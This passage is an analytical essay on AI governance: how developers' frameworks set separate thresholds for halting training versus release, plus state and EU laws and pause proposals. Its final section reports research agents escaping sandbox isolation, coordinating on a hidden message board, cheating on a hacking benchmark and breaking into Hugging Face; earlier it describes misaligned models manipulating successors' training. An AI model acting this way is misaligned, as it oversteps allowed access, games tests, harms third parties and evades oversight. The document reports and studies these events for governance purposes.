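The second link is data. Users show a developer where its model fails and what they want it to do, and the developer can use their conversations to train a more capable model. Defenders can answer that the developer controls this link. It can exclude customers' conversations from training, or use them only to improve its filters and refusals. It can also train a model without customer data, for example by having it practise repairing programs.

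Another reason to think that users' data can reduce risk is that what users discover about a model can warn the developer about the successor it is building. Mowshowitz pointed out that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything a model can do in the way that the internet will after release. But the same discoveries often help with capability too. A record of an agent failing at a long task may reveal a safety problem and also show the developer how to make the agent succeed. The reply that users' data reduces risk is therefore convincing only if the company limits how it uses the data and lets someone check.

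The third link is the model's own work on its successor, which could be far riskier than the other two. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems used extensively inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A misaligned model could pass its faults on to the next one and hide them from the people checking it. In this case, the extra risk from using one model while training another could be larger than the risk of doing either alone.

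A defender can correctly reply that this danger does not depend on release, because employees can use a model to help develop its successor before any customer has access. Withholding the product would not reduce the danger, so it belongs in *b*, the risk of continuing to train. This reply keeps the release and training decisions separate, but it makes *b* larger. A company that relies on it has to count the model's research work when deciding whether training is safe, and needs a condition for internal use that takes effect before that work begins.

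The two decisions are therefore harder to separate the more a company relies on the model for income, for capability-training data from its users, and for work on its successor.

### Two tests, but no reason for a higher threshold

Training brings a model into existence and release gives customers access to it, which is a sound reason to have a separate test for each decision. But that difference doesn't justify requiring a model to be more dangerous before the company restricts training than before it restricts release. If anything, it may be a reason to restrict training at a lower level of danger, because the weights exist, and the model can act inside the company, before any customer has access.

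Mowshowitz made this objection in the article in which he welcomed the two thresholds. A developer that stops only when its model reaches the critical level has already built a critical model, which he called "a dangerous thing to have around at all". He wanted OpenAI to stop earlier, when further training could plausibly take a model across the threshold. He also argued that mitigations should count only if they were in force throughout training, because a model that is at the critical level without them for even part of its training is already a danger.

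OpenAI's framework requires security controls against theft during development at the High threshold, the same threshold it uses for release. At High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, but only for large-scale internal use. It requires other safeguards during training only when a model has reached the Critical threshold or OpenAI expects it to, and it requires a halt to training only once the model has reached Critical. Misaligned action has a different cause from misuse, but that does not explain why these requirements apply later than those for release.

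To justify a higher threshold for training than for release, a developer must also argue that a model of a given ability is less dangerous in the laboratory than after release. This is plausible for a model that could help someone make biological weapons, because a limited number of vetted employees are much less likely to include a terrorist than the general public. It is less plausible for a model that can break out of the systems meant to contain it, or one that does much of the company's research. Such a model may be most dangerous inside the laboratory, where its safety training is unfinished and it may have access to the code and computers that will produce its successor.

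## The argument that the split serves the developer's business

If the difference in risk does not justify restricting release earlier than training, the difference in cost may explain why companies do it. A late release costs a developer some months of sales, while a training halt delays every model that follows. Critics argue that the frameworks place early limits on release, which is cheaper to restrict, and only late, vague limits on training. This argument does not require that anyone at the companies planned it that way. Outsiders cannot see motives, but they can see how a company wrote and applied its rules.

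### What each rule costs

Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, and each model earns 10 million dollars a month more than the one before. Delaying one release by two months costs 20 million dollars, though the developer can recover some of that by selling access to selected customers in the meantime. Halting training for two months makes every later model two months late. If four models are due over the next two years, the halt costs 80 million dollars (4 × 20 million), unless the developer can catch up. The developer may also permanently lose customers to a rival that kept training.

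Delaying a release also preserves the developer's research lead, because employees can use the withheld model to build the next one. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, although the company never released it to customers.

OpenAI's framework imposes the smaller of these costs at its lower threshold, High, which requires release safeguards that the company can usually build in a limited time. It requires OpenAI to halt training only at Critical, which no model reached in the framework's first two and a half years. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and that freedom is worth more to it in decisions about training, where a strict judgement costs more.

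### What the framework obliges OpenAI to do

The most systematic study of OpenAI's discretion is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025). They used a method from affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users. The method grades how strongly a text pushes someone towards an action. A text that "demands" or "refuses" something leaves no way around it, one that "requests", "encourages" or "discourages" something can be worked around, and one that "allows" something is neutral. The researchers graded version 2 of the framework as it applies to OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the dangers that OpenAI tests for with the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks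 from the research literature.

They found that the framework requests tests in three of the 24 categories but does not demand any. They also concluded that it encourages releasing models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones against the advisory group's recommendation.

The finding that OpenAI requires nothing of itself depends largely on the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially only a PDF file, and no PDF can force a company to act. A much stricter voluntary policy would fail the same test. The point about medium capabilities is also fairly weak, since OpenAI's 2023 rules already allowed the release of models with medium capabilities.

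The finding about the chief executive is more useful. In the paper's tables of what the three decision-makers can do, the only sentence graded as a refusal denies the advisory group the power to "filibuster". A document cannot literally refuse anything, but the grade does identify OpenAI's firmest wording, which protects its leadership's freedom to decide. The paper also says that the chief executive co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions, but this was out of date. It relied on the May 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, and Sam Altman left the committee that September.

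The paper is mostly about deployment, but its method extends easily to training. The framework allows further training until a model reaches Critical on the same scale, and only then calls for a halt.

### Three years of progress before a halt

Critics' best example is OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research agent or if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 pace "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of making a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in four weeks.

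*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, calculates how much progress the second condition allows. If the pace must last for *m* months, the models advance in that time as much as they would have in 5*m* months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI does not define "several", so *m* has no fixed value.

| Months at five times the 2024 pace | Equivalent progress at the 2024 pace | Generations, at four weeks each |
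|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | about 3 |
| 6 | 30 months | about 6½ |
| 7 | 35 months | about 7½ |

The post uses a figure of six months, which gives two and a half years of progress before OpenAI would have to halt, and rounds this up to "roughly" three years. A figure of seven months would give nearly three years.

Both figures assume that the pace jumps to fivefold overnight. If it instead rose steadily from the 2024 pace over six months, it would average three times that pace, adding 18 months of progress before the seven months began. The total would be 53 months, or almost four and a half years. In the post's forecast, this kind of acceleration continues past fivefold, which would make the total higher still.

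OpenAI has some answers to this. The sustained speed-up is the later of the two triggers, and the other, a superhuman research agent, might come sooner. OpenAI must also apply extra safeguards during development to a model that it forecasts will reach Critical, so safeguards could still cover the years of progress. But the post objects that an agent better than the best human researchers is itself a very late warning, and OpenAI names no test for recognising one.

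The post compares OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. Seven months at double speed would bring only 14 months of progress. However, crossing Anthropic's threshold has a weaker consequence than crossing OpenAI's, since it leads to a delay only if competitors are well behind or demonstrably careful.

It is hard to tell how near OpenAI is to its own threshold. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. But the threshold is a fivefold increase in how fast models improve, and the available computing power and the time needed for experiments limit how much the extra output can speed up that improvement.

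The post calls the threshold "hardly falsifiable". It cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch of how quickly pretraining algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so the post suggests that a fivefold acceleration lasting a few months might be indistinguishable from the uncertainty in the estimate. This is probably too pessimistic, since a fivefold change is larger than the range. The more serious problem is that OpenAI has not specified what to measure. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and tool use, for which the estimates are worse, and there is no agreed way to decide whether an improvement equals the step from o1 to o3.

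OpenAI also decides alone whether a model has reached Critical. According to the post, the safety report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. OpenAI has since let in more outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes its work with four organisations, including METR, to evaluate its models' alignment and the company's safeguards and monitoring. This is a real improvement, but it does not give anyone outside OpenAI the decision about Critical.

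The post instead proposes a halt once a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would decide when a model had passed the limit. The post concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary, and testing models against it would require many tasks that take people two months, which are expensive to make. Still, anyone could see whether the company had kept to the limit.

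### The charge against Anthropic

The best-known version of the convenience argument concerns Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges: Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

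Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories include people who want AI development stopped and people who want it as fast as possible. Their number and variety show how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the statement is a short declaration that does not analyse the company's rules. It is relevant here because the signatories object to what Anthropic is building, and filters on the products it sells, however good, would not address that objection.

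Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied to similar criticism in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's list of choices that made the public safer at a cost to the company. They include very strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, support for California's Senate Bill 53, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly.

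The list is good evidence that Anthropic does not always do whatever earns the most. It also fits the pattern critics describe, because every item concerns customers, policy, disclosure or money, and none is a halt to training. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, to whom Amodei was replying, had complained about heavy spending on computing power to speed up Anthropic's own research. Amodei called the spending ordinary business. A month later Anthropic delayed a training run, so the pattern now has an exception.

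### What the defenders can reply

A company that cared only about convenience could have left out any condition for halting training, as Amazon, Naver and xAI did. But OpenAI's first framework set a limit on development, and Anthropic's early policy did not allow training to proceed until the company met its security standard, the more expensive of its two standards.

Critics answer that a promise about a distant threshold requires little of a company at first but benefits it immediately. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects testimony on this from April 2026. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which its employees told him that the policy bound the company. He thinks this made working there more socially acceptable. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic also used the commitments to recruit staff who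 worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts part of this and says the company's early language showed poor judgement. So the existence of a rule on training is only modest evidence of principle, and better evidence comes once the rule requires the company to give something up.

OpenAI may have reasons other than business for setting the thresholds for a halt so high. It places Critical where it expects new kinds of danger to begin, and a halt is a drastic step to take for anything less. This explanation is least convincing for self-improvement. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that self-improvement may already be starting to accelerate at High, and that by then it needs to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security. However, it requires only the security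 controls at that level.

Vague wording can also be innocent. Thomas says it was extremely hard to specify sensible thresholds years in advance. But a company's early ignorance doesn't justify leaving it as the only judge once it knows more.

The most important reply, which Anthropic gave for its February rewrite, is that a developer that halts alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Amodei adds that a responsible company influences the industry far more from the frontier than from behind it. OpenAI reasons similarly, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and wants all developers to adopt common thresholds, though it has not said exactly where the first threshold would be.

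This may well be true, and it would justify different rules for release and training even if the two were equally dangerous. A company can hold back a product for two months and remain at the frontier, but it would probably fall behind if it stopped training for a year. But the argument supports exactly what is in the company's commercial interest, at every level of danger, for as long as any careless rival is close. Mowshowitz expects it to become an all-purpose excuse. The argument is also weaker against short halts than against long ones, and a framework could distinguish between them, though none of the three companies' frameworks does.

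### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations fit the text of the frameworks, so reading them cannot settle the dispute. The explanations lead to different predictions about what a developer will do when a model reaches a threshold and following the rule becomes expensive.

| Event | If convenience explains the split | If principle explains it |
|---|---|---|
| A model nears or reaches a threshold | The company raises the threshold, drops it or reads it more narrowly | The company applies the rule as written, or makes it stricter |
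| The company halts training | It stops the work it can most easily spare | It stops whatever creates the danger, including its most valuable runs |
| The halt ends | A product is ready or a rival is catching up | The company has met a safety condition that it stated beforehand |
| Someone asks for proof | The company gives its own assurance | Outsiders can examine the evidence |

There is already some evidence on the first row. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached "medium" in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and the old rules would have blocked their release at the next level up. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and later gave up its general commitment to pause. Policies outside the frameworks have also changed. Reviewers for the Future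 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

These cases favour the convenience explanation, but not decisively. OpenAI and Anthropic gave reasons for changing their frameworks, and some were good. People are most likely to notice a badly designed rule's faults when they have to apply it, so even an honest company would revise its rules at times that look suspicious. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their timing, and each of these revisions loosened a restriction. However, Anthropic acted as the principle explanation predicts when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them.

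For years, critics predicted that there would be no halts. Mowshowitz reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once saw a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 is the first event that might qualify, although no commitment forced it.

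A halt can help show whether safety or business explains a company's decisions only if the safety condition and the product schedule would end it on different dates. If the company meets its condition in the same week that its product is ready, the halt fits both explanations. A finished product that waits because the condition is unmet supports the safety explanation, and training that restarts on schedule although the condition is unmet supports the business one. Outsiders can recognise either case only if the company publishes the condition before the halt ends and makes it specific enough for them to tell whether it has been met. When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, it said that many of the paused workloads would stay paused until they met a new security standard, and that its largest run would wait for more evidence of alignment. An auditor could check whether the workloads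 meet the security standard, but the alignment condition leaves OpenAI to decide how much evidence is enough.

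## Laws and proposals that draw the line in other places

A developer that decides for itself when to end a training halt will struggle to prove that it acted for safety rather than business reasons. Legislators could write the conditions for ending a halt into law, but the laws they have passed mostly regulate what developers publish. California's and New York's laws focus on release and internal use and barely regulate training. The European Union's code of practice also covers development, but it relies on the developer to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 would reverse the companies' order by stopping training first while the current model stays on sale.

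### California: a review before release and extensive internal use

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The word therefore refers only to release, and the law deals with internal use separately.

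A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". By the day of release, it must also publish a summary of the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

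SB 53 requires no matching review before a developer starts or continues a training run. Its definition of catastrophic risk does include harm from developing or storing a model, and the developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights. But the law gives no official the power to block a training run, a release or internal use. The remedy is a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

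The duty to follow one's own framework could still affect training. If a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to halt training at some threshold, it breaks the law by continuing. But the developer chooses what to promise, and it can withdraw the promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes a strict promise more credible, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against making one.

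The state may also learn about an unreleased model through an incident report. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the developer has 15 days to report it, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement applies only when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

### New York: much the same duties, from January 2027

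New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

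The amendments bring New York's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the legislature kept most of the original transparency duties but now defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power. Since these duties are to explain and disclose, New York's line should fall roughly where California's does.

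New York's law differs from California's mainly in who can change the rules later. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have rulemaking authority. California's emergency office has a much narrower power to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. New York could therefore ask for more detail about training without passing another law, although the power to make disclosure rules would not necessarily let the office halt a training run.

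### The European code, as OpenAI applies it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a way to show they have done so. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that disclosures under the EU rules go directly to regulators, whereas California's transparency reports go to the public.

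OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company will meet its Californian and European duties. If OpenAI finds that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for safety, it may approve the model for "continued development and internal use", and the same finding allows it to release the model. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, this document does not set a higher threshold for development than for release.

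The single test is less strict on training than it looks. OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model with unacceptable risk until further mitigations have sufficiently reduced that risk, but the document has no equivalent commitment to stop development. The document also covers only models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use that might get around oversight, so a model still in training could fall outside it. The highest cybersecurity tier closely matches the Critical threshold, but reaching that tier does not require OpenAI to halt development.

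OpenAI designates this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. It therefore appears that California law requires OpenAI to comply with a document that has no halt clause, while the Preparedness Framework, which has one, remains voluntary. The state could still penalise OpenAI for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which might include falsely claiming to have halted.

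The legal duties widened what OpenAI examines. The new document covers harmful manipulation and has a separate category for loss of control. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion a year earlier. The document also counts a single incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or destroys a billion dollars of property, a much lower threshold than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

| | Before release | Before extensive internal use | Before further training | Power to stop them |
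|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Review under the developer's framework; published risk summary | Review under the developer's framework; regular confidential summaries to the state | No specific step | None; civil penalties for violations |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework and duties close to California's | Probably close to California's | Probably no specific step | Mainly enforcement after a violation; a new office can make rules |
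| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Developer finds the remaining risk acceptable | The same finding, where the document applies | The same finding, where the document applies | The developer holds back the model; under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model on the market |

### The case for stopping training first

The companies' frameworks let a developer withhold a dangerous new model and continue training. Under the opposite policy, a developer whose next model may be too dangerous to build would keep serving its current model and train nothing stronger.

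The first argument for this is that people know more about the present model than about the next one. Customers have used the present model for months, attackers have tried to break it, and the developer has monitored the results and fixed some of the faults. Nobody has such experience with the next model, and tests on weaker models may not predict how it will behave. If it is misaligned, staff may find out only after they have given it access to the company's computers.

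Keeping the current model available also preserves most of the benefits. Doctors and programmers keep their tools, and people who defend computer networks can still use the model to look for flaws. The developer keeps its income, so a halt costs it less and may be easier to sustain.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government temporarily require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Any computers not used for this would stand idle, so no frontier training could take place. Training would then resume slowly, with perhaps 70 per cent of computing power reserved for customers, 25 per cent for published safety research and 5 per cent for improving capabilities.

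Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a related cap on the share of computing power that a company devotes to capabilities research. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They consider that delay too short to prevent a takeover by AI and would use the year to set up something more durable.

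The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours a conditional policy. If automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, the policy would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into serving models, building applications and making research safer. This is closer to the companies' own if-then rules, but it restricts research before it restricts the product.

### Existing models in MIRI's draft agreement

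The strictest detailed proposal would also let people keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it can be made safe. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would check whether chips were serving existing models or training new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

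A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall by two-thirds each year. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as their limit allows. At that rate of improvement, a training run within the limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Their draft therefore also restricts research that would lead to more capable general models.

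Scher and colleagues would let companies keep serving models on the condition that training stops before anyone builds a dangerous system. If a model can already cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, or can automate much of AI development, they think governments must control both its use and further training, which would require more invasive inspection. They wrote this in November 2025, months before Anthropic judged one model too dangerous for general release and OpenAI suspected that another had reached its Critical threshold. Their argument supports serving only models that are still safe, and a company's best model may no longer be one of them.

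### Amodei's proposals and a line inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would slow AI development, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who have roughly the access of employees. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

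Two of the proposals, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, address where to draw the line. The first would let the government block a commercial release, a frontier training run or an internal deployment if it presented an "unacceptable risk to the public", provided officials followed a defined administrative process. The same standard would apply to all three decisions. SB 53 does not give officials the power to block any of them.

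The second is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. If the company finished the model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would end on 30 April. Until then, it could sell the model, subject to the other rules, and its researchers could keep training a successor with the help of older models.

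The AI Futures Project suggests that developers wait about nine months before their own researchers can use a model for capabilities work. Like Anthropic's much shorter voluntary wait, this would restrict a use inside the company rather than release or training. The public could then get a model before the developer's researchers can use it for capabilities work, which the AI Futures Project sees as an advantage because society has more time to respond.

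Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming it applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research computing to be about as good as a wait, or slightly better. A cap slows progress at once, while a wait has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. They would combine the two if politics allowed. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger prefers to block internal deployment.

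Blocking a training run would be harder to administer than enforcing a fixed wait, because officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. Lifland accepts that these decisions will be contested but still supports giving officials the power to block runs, because he trusts companies even less than officials to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

### Sacks's objection

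David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he reasoned that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with a single family of models can afford but a business that makes many small custom models cannot.

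If the rules cost each developer 20 million dollars a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 20 billion dollars, but half the revenue of one that earns 40 million. The objection is therefore strong against a law that covers every developer, but weaker against one with a revenue cut-off like California's 500 million dollars, where the same cost would be at most 4 per cent of revenue. The waiting period would not affect most small custom models, because they are not at the frontier.

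VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A revenue cut-off would exempt a dangerous model from a small company. The law might therefore need a second test based on capability, which would bring back some of the expense Sacks objects to.

In September 2026 Sacks argued that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under liability, no official has to predict which model will be dangerous. But liability works mainly after a product has harmed someone, so in practice it would put most of the pressure on release. A company would have less to fear from a lawsuit over an unreleased model, and no court could secure full compensation for a catastrophe large enough to ruin the company.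 Amodei would keep existing liability alongside new regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone.

### How serving can feed the next run

If a developer halts training but keeps serving its current model, that model can still contribute to the next one. Its sales can fund the next training run, and the developer may buy more chips to meet demand, so it could start a larger run when the halt ends. In that case the halt only postpones the danger, particularly if it ends on a fixed date without any improvement in safety.

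The computers are the more immediate problem, because a company can often switch chips from answering customers' questions to research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction on AI research, including a delay on internal use, requires verified accounts of how a company uses its computers. Otherwise the company could obey the rule only on the machines that auditors watch.

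Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company would log each job, who ran it and what data it used, then sort the jobs by whether they contributed to capabilities. Serving a customer would count as capabilities work if the company later trained on the answers. In a fuller version of the plan, Larsen and Dean concede that the basic method would not stop a determined cheater. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, which might still leave room for useful hidden research under a total halt.

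Developers may also have reason to give customers less computing power than they do now. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 per cent. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. But the model sets a deadline for every advance in capability, which rules out an indefinite halt to training. Its results are therefore better evidence for giving safety research more computing power than for rejecting a halt.

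### What a workable version would have to forbid

A rule that merely banned "new training runs" would leave most of these routes open. To stop progress towards a stronger model while serving continued, it would have to forbid a developer from:

- training a more capable model, including by further reinforcement learning on the one it serves;
- moving computers from customers to capabilities research, whether its own or rented;
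- using its models internally to design, test or generate data for a stronger one;
- training on customers' conversations or other records from serving;
- buying data that AI has generated elsewhere, since an outside company could otherwise do part of the work and sell back the results;
- stockpiling data or finished experiments for use as soon as the halt ends.

Safety research would need an exemption, which a developer could abuse because much safety work also improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project would require the developer to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used the exemption for capabilities research would then be paying for work that its competitors could use for free. But a developer might keep its most advanced methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the most advanced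 models.

The rule would also have to specify which existing models a developer may keep using. The rule could allow the developer to keep serving the model it sells, but not to use a stronger one that it has finished but not released. If the rule allowed both, the developer could still use the less familiar model internally during a training halt.

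## Harm from models that have not been released

Rules on training and internal use are worthwhile only if a model can do serious harm before it is released. People who are satisfied with the companies' current rules and people who want stricter ones disagree about how large that danger is. In 2025 both sides argued mostly from forecasts. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, so both sides now have an actual incident to discuss.

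### The warnings of 2025

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before release suits cars and toys, in METR's view, because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. But an unreleased model could be stolen or secretly misused by employees, or it could try to sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. METR thought a model might attempt this even during training. It recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and secure their existing weights before developing stronger models.

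Later that year Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, warned that there seemed to be no governance of how companies use their most advanced systems internally. It was most worried about a misaligned system taking part in AI research and a few people gaining great power without anyone outside noticing.

Both organisations had good evidence that developers' policies concentrated on release, but the harm from unreleased models was a forecast. METR gave no example of an unreleased model that had hurt anyone. It argued by analogy with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strict security long before deployment.

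### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of them, Internal Model 1, was responsible for most of what followed. It was comparable in scale to the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had cut off many of the training environments from the internet and from one another, but the agents, copies of a model that each worked on a separate task, found ways around both restrictions.

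- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server, which gradually becomes a message board.
- **26 May:** An agent reaches the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this behaviour in late May, but its significance does not reach the people who later handle the response.
- **4 to 8 July:** The agents' activity brings down the server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the messages, and resumes its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents have a new message board.
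- **10 to 13 July:** Agents obtain credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and break into its systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an AI agent of unknown origin has attacked it.
- **19 to 21 July:** OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert. The company traces the attack to its own models and announces this publicly.

The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents searched other companies' systems for solutions. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grading software also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

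Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to add that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, and agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found and used access keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

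OpenAI deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 and restricted researchers' access to it. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. Researchers from the two organisations worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Hugging Face's records support the account of the break-in. The public depends largely on OpenAI for information about the missed warnings in May and the discovery on 19 July.

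### A breach below the threshold for a halt

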